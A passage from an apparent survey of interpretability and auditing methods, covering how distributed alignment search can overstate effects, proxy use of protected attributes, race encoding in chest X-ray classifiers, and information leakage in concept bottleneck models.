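In the example, cos θ is 0.6 and the ratio is 1.33. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle at the *readout*, the final activation from which a language model computes its next-word scores. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3.3. If θ is exactly 90°, whole-state patching has no effect, but patching along the midway direction still has one, as in the version of the three-neuron network without neuron 3.

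### Changing only the training objective

Whether DAS learns such a direction depends on its training objective. The usual objective is cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the patched model is as confident as the unpatched model is on the real source input.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this at the readout, where the right size of the effect is known. Everything after the readout depends only on the activation there, so patching the whole state has exactly the *total effect*, the change in the output when the whole input is replaced by the source. On a film-review sentiment task, DAS with cross-entropy produced 2.0 to 4.8 times the total effect across six small models. In tests of many other tasks on fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and each model's median was between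 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect.

They then changed only the objective, replacing it with a squared error that is minimized when the patch produces each pair's total effect. Starting from the same initial directions, DAS now ended a median of 3.0% away from the total effect. The models and inputs were the same, so most of the excess must have come from the original objective.

Inside the network, a single location usually carries only part of the total effect, so the researchers measured the effect of whole-state patching at each location. DAS with cross-entropy significantly exceeded this effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations in the six small models. With squared error, DAS still exceeded it at most locations when the target was the total effect, but gave results close to it when the target was the effect of whole-state patching.

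When an intervention is trained to produce a certain effect, achieving that effect is not independent evidence about the model. A better comparison is to patch along the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of input, since finding that direction involves no training on the output. Patching along it also had nearly the same effect as patching the whole state on most tasks.

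At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. These cases are the most worrying for a test of outside information, because DAS alone would suggest that the model uses information there. The median DAS effect at these locations was only 0.04 times the total effect, but one in ten was above 0.43.

Much of the excess inside the network comes from changes in attention. A learned patch can make later positions attend more to the patched position, even where replacing the whole activation would not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed the attention weights at their base-run values, 58% of the summed excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its summed effect.

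### Alignment maps that learn the task

The original form of DAS can only rotate activations. A more flexible method could find information that the network encodes nonlinearly, but it could also do the computation itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies *alignment maps*, reversible functions that convert activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm and back.

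If the map can be any reversible function, it can provably align any network with any algorithm for the same task. The proof requires, among other things, that the network solves the task, that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input, and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that produces it. Roughly, the map can then recover the input from the activation, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer.

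An unrestricted map would make the test useless for detecting outside information. If heads and tails always match in colour in the data, such a map could align the same detector with either "report the tail's colour" or "report the head's colour". The rewriting loophole in causal scrubbing creates a similar problem.

In the experiments, training found such maps. On a task that asks whether two pairs both contain equal items or both contain unequal items, a nonlinear map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on small networks with random weights. On a task that involves completing sentences with the right name, nonlinear maps reached nearly 100% on untrained language models and also aligned the algorithm with two small trained models that could not do the task. The accuracy of rotations followed the model's own performance more closely but sometimes exceeded it, so restricting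 the map to rotations reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Testing on new examples helps expose maps that have memorised their training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the map's accuracy was low. But such testing doesn't remove the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe. On sentence templates left out of training, DAS with cross-entropy still exceeded the total effect in all 13 models for which they report the task with two names.

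Ordinary DAS has done better on randomised controls. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, an undated blog post, tests it on BERT with an algorithm that combines negation with the relation between two words.

| Condition | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained BERT, proposed algorithm | 0.952 |
| BERT with random weights | 0.36–0.39 |
| Trained BERT, shuffled answers | 0.507 |
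| Trained BERT, random variables | 0.503 |

The post also describes randomising BERT from the output end. Randomising only the final classifier barely changed the score, but randomising the last layer as well lowered it to 0.682, even though DAS patched an earlier layer. DAS therefore depended on what the later layers had learned.

These results are good evidence that DAS cannot match just any algorithm to this model. But random labels are easy to reject, and the post acknowledges that it tested only obviously wrong algorithms. A harder test would use a wrong but plausible algorithm, such as "report the head's colour" for a detector that uses the tail. A control with random weights also cannot show how much of an effect in the trained model comes from the objective. The post notes that the original DAS experiments reached 0.64 on a very wide random network, where chance was 0.50, so a pass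 on BERT may not carry over to other networks.

### Comparing every learned effect with whole-state patching

Whole-state patching involves no training, so it cannot produce a direction fitted to the tester's hypothesis. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting its effect beside every learned effect at the same site, with confidence intervals for both. If the learned effect is larger, the tester should attribute the excess to the training objective rather than treat it as stronger evidence. If only the learned patch has an effect, the tester should not conclude that the model uses the site.

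In one example, patching a learned direction at the word "cherished" in a film review, at layer 10 of a small Qwen model, produced 0.86 times the total effect, while patching the whole state there produced about 0.10. Holding attention fixed removed 89% of the learned direction's effect. Reporting only the 0.86 figure would greatly overstate how much sentiment information normally passes through that location.

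The comparison between a learned direction and whole-state patching should use effect size as well as accuracy. If whole-state patching already changes every answer, a learned direction with three times the effect gets the same accuracy. Whole-state patching at one position can understate how much the model uses information spread over several positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patch the site together with one other part of the text and measure what the site adds. This can still miss effects that need three or more parts.

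A learned intervention can work through a pathway the model does not normally use, even if its effect is no larger than that of patching the whole state. In the three-neuron network, replacing all three neurons changes the output from 1 to 5, and so does patching along the misleading direction. Because comparing effect sizes cannot distinguish these cases, the tester still needs to check for disconnected and dormant parts before claiming that the model uses the learned direction.

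Like ordinary patching, whole-state patching isolates the outside information only if the source and base have the same designated input. With such pairs, the tester should report a learned effect as evidence of use only up to the size of the whole-state effect at that site.

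## Outside information inferred from the designated input

A component can depend on a forbidden fact that it never receives if it infers that fact from permitted data. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) cites the retailer Target, which drew criticism in 2012 for inferring from customers' purchases that they were pregnant and marketing baby products to them. Suppose a program that chooses who sees such adverts receives only purchase histories. Changing the pregnancy status in a customer's record has no effect because the program never reads it, so the program passes every test that changes the outside information while holding the designated input fixed.

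The program therefore respects a channel restriction, because it reads only purchases, but it violates a content restriction if a customer would have bought different things, and seen different adverts, had she not been pregnant. Deleting the obvious fields rarely prevents such violations. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that race and gender remained quite predictable from job applications after the applicants' names, pronouns, titles and colleges were removed.

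### Proxy use

Testing a content restriction directly requires knowing how the purchases would have differed. Datta and colleagues avoid this by searching the program for an intermediate result that is associated with the protected fact and also affects the output. They split the program into a part p₁, which computes an intermediate result U = p₁(X) from the input *X*, and a part p₂, which computes the output from *X* and *U*. The association between *U* and the protected fact *Z* is

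d(U, Z) = 1 − [H(U | Z) + H(Z | U)] / H(U, Z),

where *H* is uncertainty in bits and H(U, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The association is 1 if *U* and *Z* determine each other and 0 if they are independent. The influence of *U* is

ι = Pr[p₂(X, p₁(X)) ≠ p₂(X, p₁(X′))],

where *X* and X′ belong to two people drawn at random. This is the chance that giving one person another's intermediate result changes the output. A program has (ε, δ)-*proxy use* of *Z* if some split has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

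In the two-bit example, component A outputs *D*, which matches *Z* in 90% of cases. If *D* is the intermediate result, H(D | Z) and H(Z | D) are both 0.47 bits and H(D, Z) is 1.47 bits, so the association is 0.36. Replacing *D* with a random draw changes the output half the time, so the influence is 0.5. A therefore has (0.36, 0.5)-proxy use of *Z*, although flipping *Z* with *D* fixed never changes its output.

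The association is measured in both directions because a one-way measure would flag nearly every model. With enough data about a person, almost any protected fact can be predicted from the whole input. But pregnancy doesn't predict someone's entire purchase history, so under a two-way measure the history as a whole is at most a weak proxy for pregnancy.

### Four ways to choose who sees an advert

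Datta and colleagues illustrate the definition with a retailer. Products a₁ and a₂, such as prenatal vitamins, indicate pregnancy, while n₁ and n₂, such as camping gear, indicate its absence. The percentages in the table assume that each customer buys one of the four products, all four are equally common, and a purchase always reveals whether the customer is pregnant. Half of the pregnant customers and half of the others are "engaged", meaning that they look at adverts.

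| Example | Who is sent the baby advert | Share of pregnant customers | Share of others | Proxy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | Customers whose pharmacy data show a pregnancy | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Inferred use | Buyers of a₁ or a₂ | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| No use | Buyers of a₁ or n₁ | 50% | 50% | No |
| Masked use | Engaged buyers of a₁ or a₂, and unengaged buyers of n₁ or n₂ | 50% | 50% | Yes |

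In the masked case, the retailer hides its targeting by also sending adverts to people who are not pregnant and will not look at them. The version in the table reduces the association between adverts and pregnancy to exactly zero, so a log of adverts and pregnancies looks the same as in the "no use" case. But the masked program contains the step "bought a₁ or a₂", which has an association of 1 and an influence of 0.5. Splitting the log by engagement would also expose the targeting, but only if the auditor knew to do so.

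The "no use" verdict depends on treating "bought a₁ or n₁" as a single step. If the program checks for the two products separately, the check for a₁ has an association of 0.21 with pregnancy and an influence of 0.31. An auditor with low thresholds would report that check, even though the program as a whole sends adverts to both groups equally.

### Why the definition depends on how the program is written

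Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on input-output behaviour can meet four requirements:

- A program uses *Z* if *Z* is one of its inputs and affects the output.
- Replacing an input with a computation that always gives the same value doesn't change the verdict.
- Adding or removing an input that has no effect doesn't change the verdict.
- A program whose inputs are independent of *Z* doesn't use *Z*.

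In the proof, *X* and *Z* are independent fair bits and *Y* = *X* XOR *Z*. By the first requirement, a program that outputs *Y* XOR *Z* uses *Z*. Adding *X* as an idle input changes nothing. Replacing *Y* with *X* XOR *Z* gives a program that computes *X* XOR *Z* XOR *Z*, which equals *X*. *Z* now has no effect, so it can be removed. The remaining program reads *X* and outputs it. By the second and third requirements, this program still uses *Z*, but by the fourth it does not, because *X* is independent of *Z*.

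An auditor who cares only about what changes the output can reject the second requirement, since *Z* cancels out of X XOR Z XOR Z. Datta and colleagues keep a version of the requirement and define proxy use by the program's text rather than its behaviour. Two programs that behave identically can therefore get different verdicts, so an operator could hide a proxy by rewriting the code. Datta and colleagues assume that the operator doesn't try to evade the audit.

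### Finding and removing proxies

The detection algorithm uses a dataset that includes the protected fact to measure the association and influence of every expression in the program, and reports the expressions that reach both thresholds. A person then judges whether each reported use is acceptable. If one is not, the repair algorithm tries replacing the expression, or expressions inside or next to it, with constants. It keeps the most accurate version that brings the association or the influence below its threshold, and repeats this until no unacceptable use remains.

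Datta and colleagues tested an algorithm for detecting proxies on decision trees, logistic regression and random forests. One tree predicted income from US census data without marital status. The algorithm found that the tree relied on relationship status, which is nearly the same as marital status. When the researchers removed relationship status and retrained the tree, a new proxy appeared that combined age, sex and capital losses. Repairing the tree removed this proxy and left most of the tree unchanged.

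In another test, they inserted a tree that predicted students' alcohol use into random places in a tree that predicted grades. The algorithm found this proxy every time. The more influence the proxy had, the more predictions the repair changed.

The search considers one expression at a time, so it can miss many weak proxies that matter only in combination. Linear models also have exponentially many groups of terms to check. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, replace the search with an optimisation. For a model Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, they consider every component

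P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1.

The association is the squared correlation between *P* and *Z*, and the influence is Var(P)/Var(Ŷ). A fast approximate version can prove that no proxy reaches the thresholds, but it sometimes reports a proxy that doesn't exist.

Neural networks are harder to treat as programs. Datta and colleagues note that a deep network written in their language would be prohibitively large, and they left the problem to future work. Later studies look for protected attributes, such as race and gender, in a network's activations. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) examined language models that make hiring decisions. It found that alignment training shifts their internal representation of disability towards lower hiring odds and their representations of gender and race towards higher odds. *Robustly Improving LLM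 Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) recommends correcting such biases in the internal representations rather than by prompts alone. Research on medical images has tested more directly whether a network uses a fact it could infer.

### Race in chest X-rays

A chest X-ray classifier is meant to detect signs of disease. Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that neural networks can also predict a patient's recorded race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, which radiologists cannot do. The cues are spread over the whole image, so covering one region doesn't remove them. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a study that predicted race from the distribution of grey levels alone.

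In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) investigated whether disease classifiers use race to make predictions. They trained classifiers on two American datasets, CheXpert (127,118 scans) and MIMIC-CXR (183,207 scans), then trained probes to predict race from each network's features. The table shows the probes' AUC for identifying each racial group in CheXpert.

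| Source of the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease classifier | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease classifier trained only on White patients | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe predicted race as well from a network that had never been trained on X-rays as it did from the disease classifier. Its success is therefore not evidence that the classifier learned to recognise race through training on disease.

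The researchers then set a threshold at which the classifier wrongly reported "no finding" for 20% of patients who had a finding. Among Black patients, the rate was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. When they resampled the test sets so that the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and rates of disease, these figures fell to 20% and 21%. A gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In the resampled CheXpert data, the classifier detected 72% of effusions in Black patients, 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients.

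Resampling shows that much of the first disparity came from the mix of patients. It can't show whether the classifier uses race, because equal rates can mask that use, and rates can differ even when the classifier ignores race.

Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. This might have improved disease prediction if race were useful for detecting disease, but accuracy hardly changed. The joint network's average AUC for predicting race was about 0.17 higher than that of the probes on the ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier therefore seems to encode race less strongly, though a weak encoding could still affect its output.

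Finally, they inspected the directions along which the features varied most. In the ordinary classifier, the main direction separated patients by disease, and only one of three comparisons between racial groups along that direction was significant. In the joint network, disease appeared mostly in the second direction and race in the third and fourth. However, the ordinary classifier's scores for effusion differed significantly between Black patients and the other groups. The researchers found no strong evidence that the classifiers use race, but warned that this kind of inspection can miss weak relationships.

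### Removing race from the features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested whether a linear disease classifier uses information about patient attributes. They took features from six pretrained networks for 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images and subtracted the part that a linear regression could predict from a patient attribute. They then retrained the classifier on the remainder and measured the fall in AUC, averaged over ten findings.

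| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Fall in disease AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The strength of an attribute's association with the finding in patient records explained about half of the variation in how much removing the attribute mattered. How easily a probe could predict the attribute was a much poorer guide.

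This is good evidence that these classifiers don't need a linear race signal to be accurate, but weaker evidence that they don't use one. Because the researchers retrained the classifier after each removal, it could switch to other cues. Keeping the classifier fixed and comparing each patient's score before and after removal would test use more directly. The removal was also only linear, and a nonlinear probe still predicted race afterwards with an AUC of 0.91. With nonlinear erasure, race and sex still had the smallest effects of the five attributes tested.

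AUC can hide a relevant effect too. It depends only on the order of the scores, so raising every Black patient's score by the same amount would move more of them over the threshold without changing the AUC among Black patients. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found such a pattern. They trained 117 linear classifiers on features from nine pretrained networks, covering 13 findings, and compared racial groups within each hospital. No difference in AUC was significant, but in MIMIC-CXR the false positive rate differed significantly in 107 classifiers, typically by 12 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups. In CheXpert, it differed in 54, typically by 6 points.

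A classifier that uses race could produce such shifts, but so could differences between the groups in age, illness or the way hospitals take the images. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age from the same hospital and with the same X-ray view, differences remained in most classifiers, but the groups may still have differed in illness. The shifts were about as large with features from a network with random weights, so pretraining is probably not the cause. The final classifier could still be using race, since Glocker and colleagues predicted race even from random features.

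The two 2026 studies also seem to disagree about AUC. Kim and colleagues report an average AUC gap of 0.069 between the best and worst racial groups, and removing race barely changed it. But the gap between the highest and lowest of four estimates is always positive, even when the groups' true AUCs are equal. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a typical gap of 0.046 in MIMIC-CXR, where they observed 0.060. Much of the gap that Kim and colleagues still found after removing race may therefore be noise.

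Another approach is to remove parts of the image from which the classifier could infer race. Sutariya and Petersen cropped each image to a box around the lungs. On images from a hospital not used in training, this lowered the AUC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely affected the AUC for diagnosis (0.742 to 0.738). Blanking out everything outside the lungs lowered the race AUC further, to 0.566, but also lowered the diagnosis AUC to 0.696. Neither method changed race prediction much on images from the training hospital.

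### When a proxy is relevant in its own right

An intermediate result can predict a protected fact and also be a legitimate reason for a decision. Datta and colleagues tested a model that predicted which students would struggle, and found that it relied on whether a student studied very little, a proxy for alcohol use. They considered this acceptable because study time plainly matters for grades, but would have been more concerned if the proxy had been the father's education. They also found it potentially troubling that a model for targeting contraceptive adverts used low education as a proxy for religion.

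The formulas treat all these cases alike because they measure association and influence, not relevance. The model's computation is the same whether we say it uses study time as study time or as a sign of drinking, so asking which one it does doesn't help. Datta and colleagues therefore leave the decision to a person, who must also choose ε and δ. Their companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), notes that American law makes similar distinctions. Business necessity can excuse the use of a proxy, and the law doesn't treat a voluntary attribute such as hairstyle as a proxy for race, however strong the correlation.

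The same problem arises with X-rays. Signs of heart failure are relevant to several lung findings, and a classifier should use them even if heart failure is more common in one racial group. Using cues from how a hospital took the image is harder to justify. *RadDiff* (2026) suggests that such non-biological differences largely explain why networks can predict race, and Sutariya and Petersen name the patient's position as a major contributor. But position may also indicate how ill a patient is, so even this cue may be relevant.

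Whether an inference counts as outside information depends on the purpose of the restriction. A channel restriction allows the inference, while a content restriction forbids it but must list the permitted reasons that correlate with the protected fact. Yeom and colleagues build such a list into their test by exempting an input and searching for proxies that don't depend on it. In one of their two law-enforcement datasets, the strongest remaining proxy was much weaker than the strongest overall, so most of the proxy use came from the exempted input. The remaining question is whether that input should be exempt, which measuring the model can't settle.

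## Information hidden in concept scores and selection masks

A proxy predicts a forbidden fact because the two are linked in the world. Training can also create such a link inside a system. If one module passes a restricted message to another, and training rewards the pair for right answers without checking what the message contains, the message may carry outside information in a code that a human reader won't notice.

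### How a score of 0.73 can carry the answer

In a concept bottleneck model, concept detectors give each concept, such as "brown tail", a score between 0 and 1, and a label predictor predicts the species from these scores. A user can correct a wrong score, and the predicted species should change accordingly. The label predictor's designated input is therefore the presence or absence of each concept. A *hard* model passes on only a 0 or 1 for each concept, while a *soft* model passes on the score itself.

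A soft concept score can encode more than whether the concept is present. Suppose two species both have brown tails, and the detector gives 0.73 to photographs of one and 0.93 to photographs of the other. Both scores mean "brown tail", so the detector is right about both species, but the label predictor can distinguish them from the score alone.

One score can even distinguish many species if it is scaled so that photographs of species number *k* score *k*. The label predictor can then give species *k* a total of 2ks − k² when the score is *s*. This total equals s² − (s − k)², so it is highest for the species whose number is closest to *s*. It is also linear in *s*, so even a linear label predictor can compute it.

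Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for carrying other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire image. The objective does favour confident scores, so a score of 0.73 for a tail that is certainly brown would raise the loss. But scores of 0.991 and 0.999 could carry the same distinction while barely raising it.

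### Measuring leakage in the scores

Researchers call this extra information *leakage*. Measures of leakage show what can be inferred from a score, unlike the locality tests described earlier, which identify the pixels that affect it.

*Concept-to-label leakage* compares how much a score and the concept's true value reveal about the label. *CBM-Bench* computes it for concept *i* as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

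where ĉᵢ is the score, cᵢ is the true value, *y* is the label and *H* is uncertainty in bits. The result for a model is the average over its concepts. In the example with two brown-tailed species, suppose that both are equally common. The true value reveals nothing about the species, while the score reveals the full 1 bit, so the leakage is 1.

*Inter-concept leakage* compares how much two scores reveal about each other with how much the true values do:

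I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ).

A positive value means, for example, that the score for "brown tail" carries information about the score for "brown head" beyond what the natural link between the two colours explains. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses a slightly different version that compares the score for one concept with the true value of the other.

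*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures on a benchmark of fictional robots. Each robot belongs to one of two types, and the researchers know the rule by which its type depends on body parts such as the feet and knees.

| Model | Concept-to-label leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 |
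| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

In the probabilistic model, the average concept representation removed about 11% more of the uncertainty about the robot's type than the concept's true value did. These figures come from a single training run, so small differences may not be meaningful.

The energy-based model seems almost free of leakage only because it bypasses its concepts. It predicts the type directly from the image and switches to predicting from the concepts only after a user corrects one. When the concepts were words chosen by software, setting at most one concept per robot to its true value lowered the model's accuracy from 85.4% to 70.7%. A leakage score covers only the concept layer, so an auditor should first trace the connections to check that the label predictor has no other input.

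The formula for concept-to-label leakage can miss leakage even without a bypass. It compares totals, so it gives zero when a score loses some information about its concept and gains the same amount of outside information about the label. It also considers one concept at a time. Two scores could jointly encode the label, as in the XOR example with a message and a key, and neither would show leakage by itself.

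### Replacing the scores

Leakage scores show that the predicted concept scores contain extra information, but not whether the label predictor uses it. To test this, researchers replace the predicted scores with the concepts' true values. This corrects the detectors' mistakes, so accuracy should rise if the label predictor relies on what the concepts mean, but it may fall if the predictor relies on extra information encoded in the scores, which the replacement removes.

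Accuracy falls most clearly in *label-free* models, which get their concept labels from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, instead of from people. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on photographs of 25 bird species. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% with human labels but lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% with label-free concepts. This result also comes from a single run.

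A fall in accuracy after replacing concept scores with "true" values doesn't prove that the label predictor was using information hidden in the scores. CLIP may represent a concept differently from how humans define it, so a "true" value can be wrong for the model. The new values may also form combinations that were absent from the label predictor's training data.

To separate these explanations, Skirzyński and colleagues also rounded each model's own output for a concept to "present" or "absent", which doesn't change what a user would read. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots where the researchers intervened.

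| Model | Source of the concepts | Own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The rule itself | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Concept embedding | The rule itself | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Probabilistic | The rule itself | −15.3 | +3.2 |
| Label-free | A list of body parts, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Label-free | Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |

For the label-free models, most or all of the damage occurred even when the stated concepts stayed the same, so wrong concept values can't be the main cause. The label predictor must have relied on information that rounding removed.

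The information removed by rounding need not be a hidden code, because a score of 0.55 also signals to the label predictor that the detector is unsure, which is arguably a legitimate part of the message. For the probabilistic model, part of the fall may also come from a poor replacement. The intervention replaces the model's representation of a concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", and these two vectors are nearly identical when the detector can't recognise the concept.

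The standard model's accuracy didn't change at all when its own answers replaced its scores. The same was true with the set of concepts on which its leakage was 0.052. The model's scores contained extra information about the label, but there is no sign that the label predictor used it.

### Retraining with shuffled concept labels

The *shuffled-label test* checks whether a type of model can classify images accurately without meaningful concepts. The tester randomly reassigns each image's full list of concept labels to another image and retrains the model. This preserves how often each concept and each combination of concepts occurs, but the labels are no longer related to the image or its class. A model that predicts the class only through the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, so higher accuracy indicates leakage.

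In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) ran this test on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, where chance accuracy is 1%. A hard model scored 1.0%. A stochastic model, which also represents how concepts depend on one another, scored 5.0%. A label-free model scored 65.3%, almost the same as its score with the real concept labels.

The label-free model probably succeeds because it passes 892 continuous numbers for each image to its label predictor. Even if none of these numbers measures the concept it is named after, together they can preserve much of what the image network computed, so the label predictor can classify the image as an ordinary network would.

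Park had to switch off a safeguard to run the test on this model. The training procedure normally discards concepts that the model has not learned to match, and with shuffled labels it would have discarded them all. The 65.3% therefore measures how much information the concept layer can carry, not how much leaks in normal use. Park obtained separate evidence by replacing predicted concepts with true ones on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes. Replacing 50 of the 143 concepts lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8% but raised the hard model's from 86.8% to 89.3%.

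A chance-level result is also weaker evidence than it seems. When the labels are random, a detector does best by predicting the concept's overall frequency for every image. Its output then hardly varies, so it can carry little hidden information. Detectors trained on real labels have outputs that vary from image to image, so they could leak information even if the shuffled version doesn't.

### The defence of leakage

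Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. A list of concepts is *incomplete* if the image contains information about the label that the true concepts lack (I(y; x | c) > 0). Most real lists are incomplete because concept labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. A model that uses only the concepts on an incomplete list can't be accurate, however well it detects them.

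PartImageNet, which has 40 concepts for 158 classes, is an extreme case. *CBM-Bench* reports that a classifier given the true concepts is right only about 12% of the time. Hard models reached 9% to 10% accuracy, soft models 71% to 75%, and an ordinary network 77%.

These figures support the defence, because they show that a strict bottleneck can make a model useless, but they also show the critics are right that a soft model's explanation can badly mislead. The soft models identified the concepts with 98% to 99% accuracy, so a user who checked the concepts would find almost no mistakes. Yet roughly 60 points of the models' task accuracy must have come from information that the listed concepts do not contain.

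Espinosa Zarlenga divides the concept layer into a part that represents the concepts *c* and a remainder *r*, and calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. First, the remainder must supply the information about the label *y* that the concepts lack, so that I(y; r | c) is close to I(y; x | c). Second, the information that a concept provides about the label must stay in that concept's own part, so that correcting the concept has the intended effect.

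To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that penalises wrong labels when every concept has its true value. If the label predictor is flexible enough and corrections leave *r* intact, the lowest possible value of this term is

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c).

H(y | c) depends only on the data, so training can't change it, and minimising the term therefore maximises the useful information in the remainder. The term doesn't guarantee the second condition, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects training to satisfy it because using the corrected concept directly is simpler than copying its information elsewhere.

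In an experiment on bird photographs, the concept list contained only 22 of the usual 112. A model with 500 additional unlabelled activations was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. The two detected the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model still responded to corrections.

Its label predictor also seemed to give the concepts sensible weights. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the two models' five most heavily weighted inputs. The models shared 4.3 of the five on average, about as many as two separately trained models without leakage (4.5). They shared only 2.0 when training omitted the added term.

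This is good evidence that a leaky model can still use its concepts properly, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain its answers, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The 26-point gain shows that the additional activations often decide the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage doesn't fully explain the label either. But that model's predictions still follow from its stated concepts, so a user can trace its mistakes.

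### The case against leakage

Critics also argue that leakage makes corrections unreliable, because changing a score may destroy or alter the hidden information along with the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that this happens. On the shortened list of bird concepts, some leaky models almost stopped responding to corrections. The added training term restored their response.

Leaked information may also fail when conditions change. In the robot benchmark, the training images covered six of ten kinds of foot, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. The concept list included only the six familiar kinds, so it couldn't be used to record whether an unfamiliar foot was pointy or flat, which affects the robot's type.

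A concept embedding model did encode this information. When Skirzyński and colleagues trained a probe on robots with unfamiliar feet, it identified the shape with 99% accuracy. But probes trained on robots with familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The model's label predictor had also learned from familiar feet, so in these runs the model was right on about 90% of robots with familiar feet but only 71% to 83% of those with unfamiliar feet.

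Leakage still helped overall before the researchers corrected the concepts. The concept embedding model scored 85.8% and the probabilistic model 86.1%, compared with 77.6% for the standard model. After the researchers corrected every concept, the three models scored within two percentage points of each other, and all remained below the 88% of an ordinary network.

Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't try to rebut the concern about changed conditions, or the related concern that leakage makes shortcuts easier to learn, and treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. That is reasonable in a defence of leaky models, but an auditor testing whether a label predictor uses outside information can't set the problem aside. For this purpose, a separate remainder is much better than a code inside the scores, because the auditor can replace the remainder with values from other images, leave the concepts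 alone and measure how the answers change.

### Attempts to remove the code

Hard models are the simplest remedy for leakage. *CBM-Bench* measured almost none in them, although they can lose a lot of accuracy when concepts are missing.

Almudévar and colleagues keep a continuous value zⱼ for each concept *j* but add a penalty on I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information that zⱼ carries about the image once the concept is known. For a binary concept, training pulls zⱼ towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. All brown tails should then get nearly the same value, which removes the code.

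The penalty doesn't always work. When *CBM-Bench* trained this design on PartImageNet, the model reached 72% accuracy. The true concepts are enough for only about 12%, so the concept layer must still have carried a lot of other information. A heavier penalty might have prevented this, but it would probably have reduced accuracy considerably.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, limit the total information that the concept layer carries about the image. They maximise

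I(z; c) + I(c; y) − β I(x; c),

where *z* is an earlier internal representation, *c* is here the predicted concepts and β sets the strength of the limit. In one soft model, this raised accuracy from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on aPY, a dataset of objects and animals. The researchers also report less leakage.

However, the objective doesn't separate leaked information from legitimate information. The second term favors concept scores that predict the label, whether or not the true concepts would predict it. The limit may therefore remove irrelevant details of the image but leave a code for the label in the scores. Almudévar and colleagues' penalty targets leakage more directly, because it applies only to information that the true concept doesn't account for.

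### A digit classified from one pixel

The same problem occurs in models with a selector and a predictor, like the system that rates film reviews from a few selected words. The predictor sees only the selected features, which users treat as an explanation, but the selector reads the whole input.

In some popular methods, the selector and the predictor learn together. If *s* is the mask, m(x, s) is the input with everything else hidden, and R(s) grows with the number of selected features, training maximises the average of

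log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s).

Here q(y | m(x, s)) is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label, and λ sets the penalty for selecting more features. Some methods replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of features selected.

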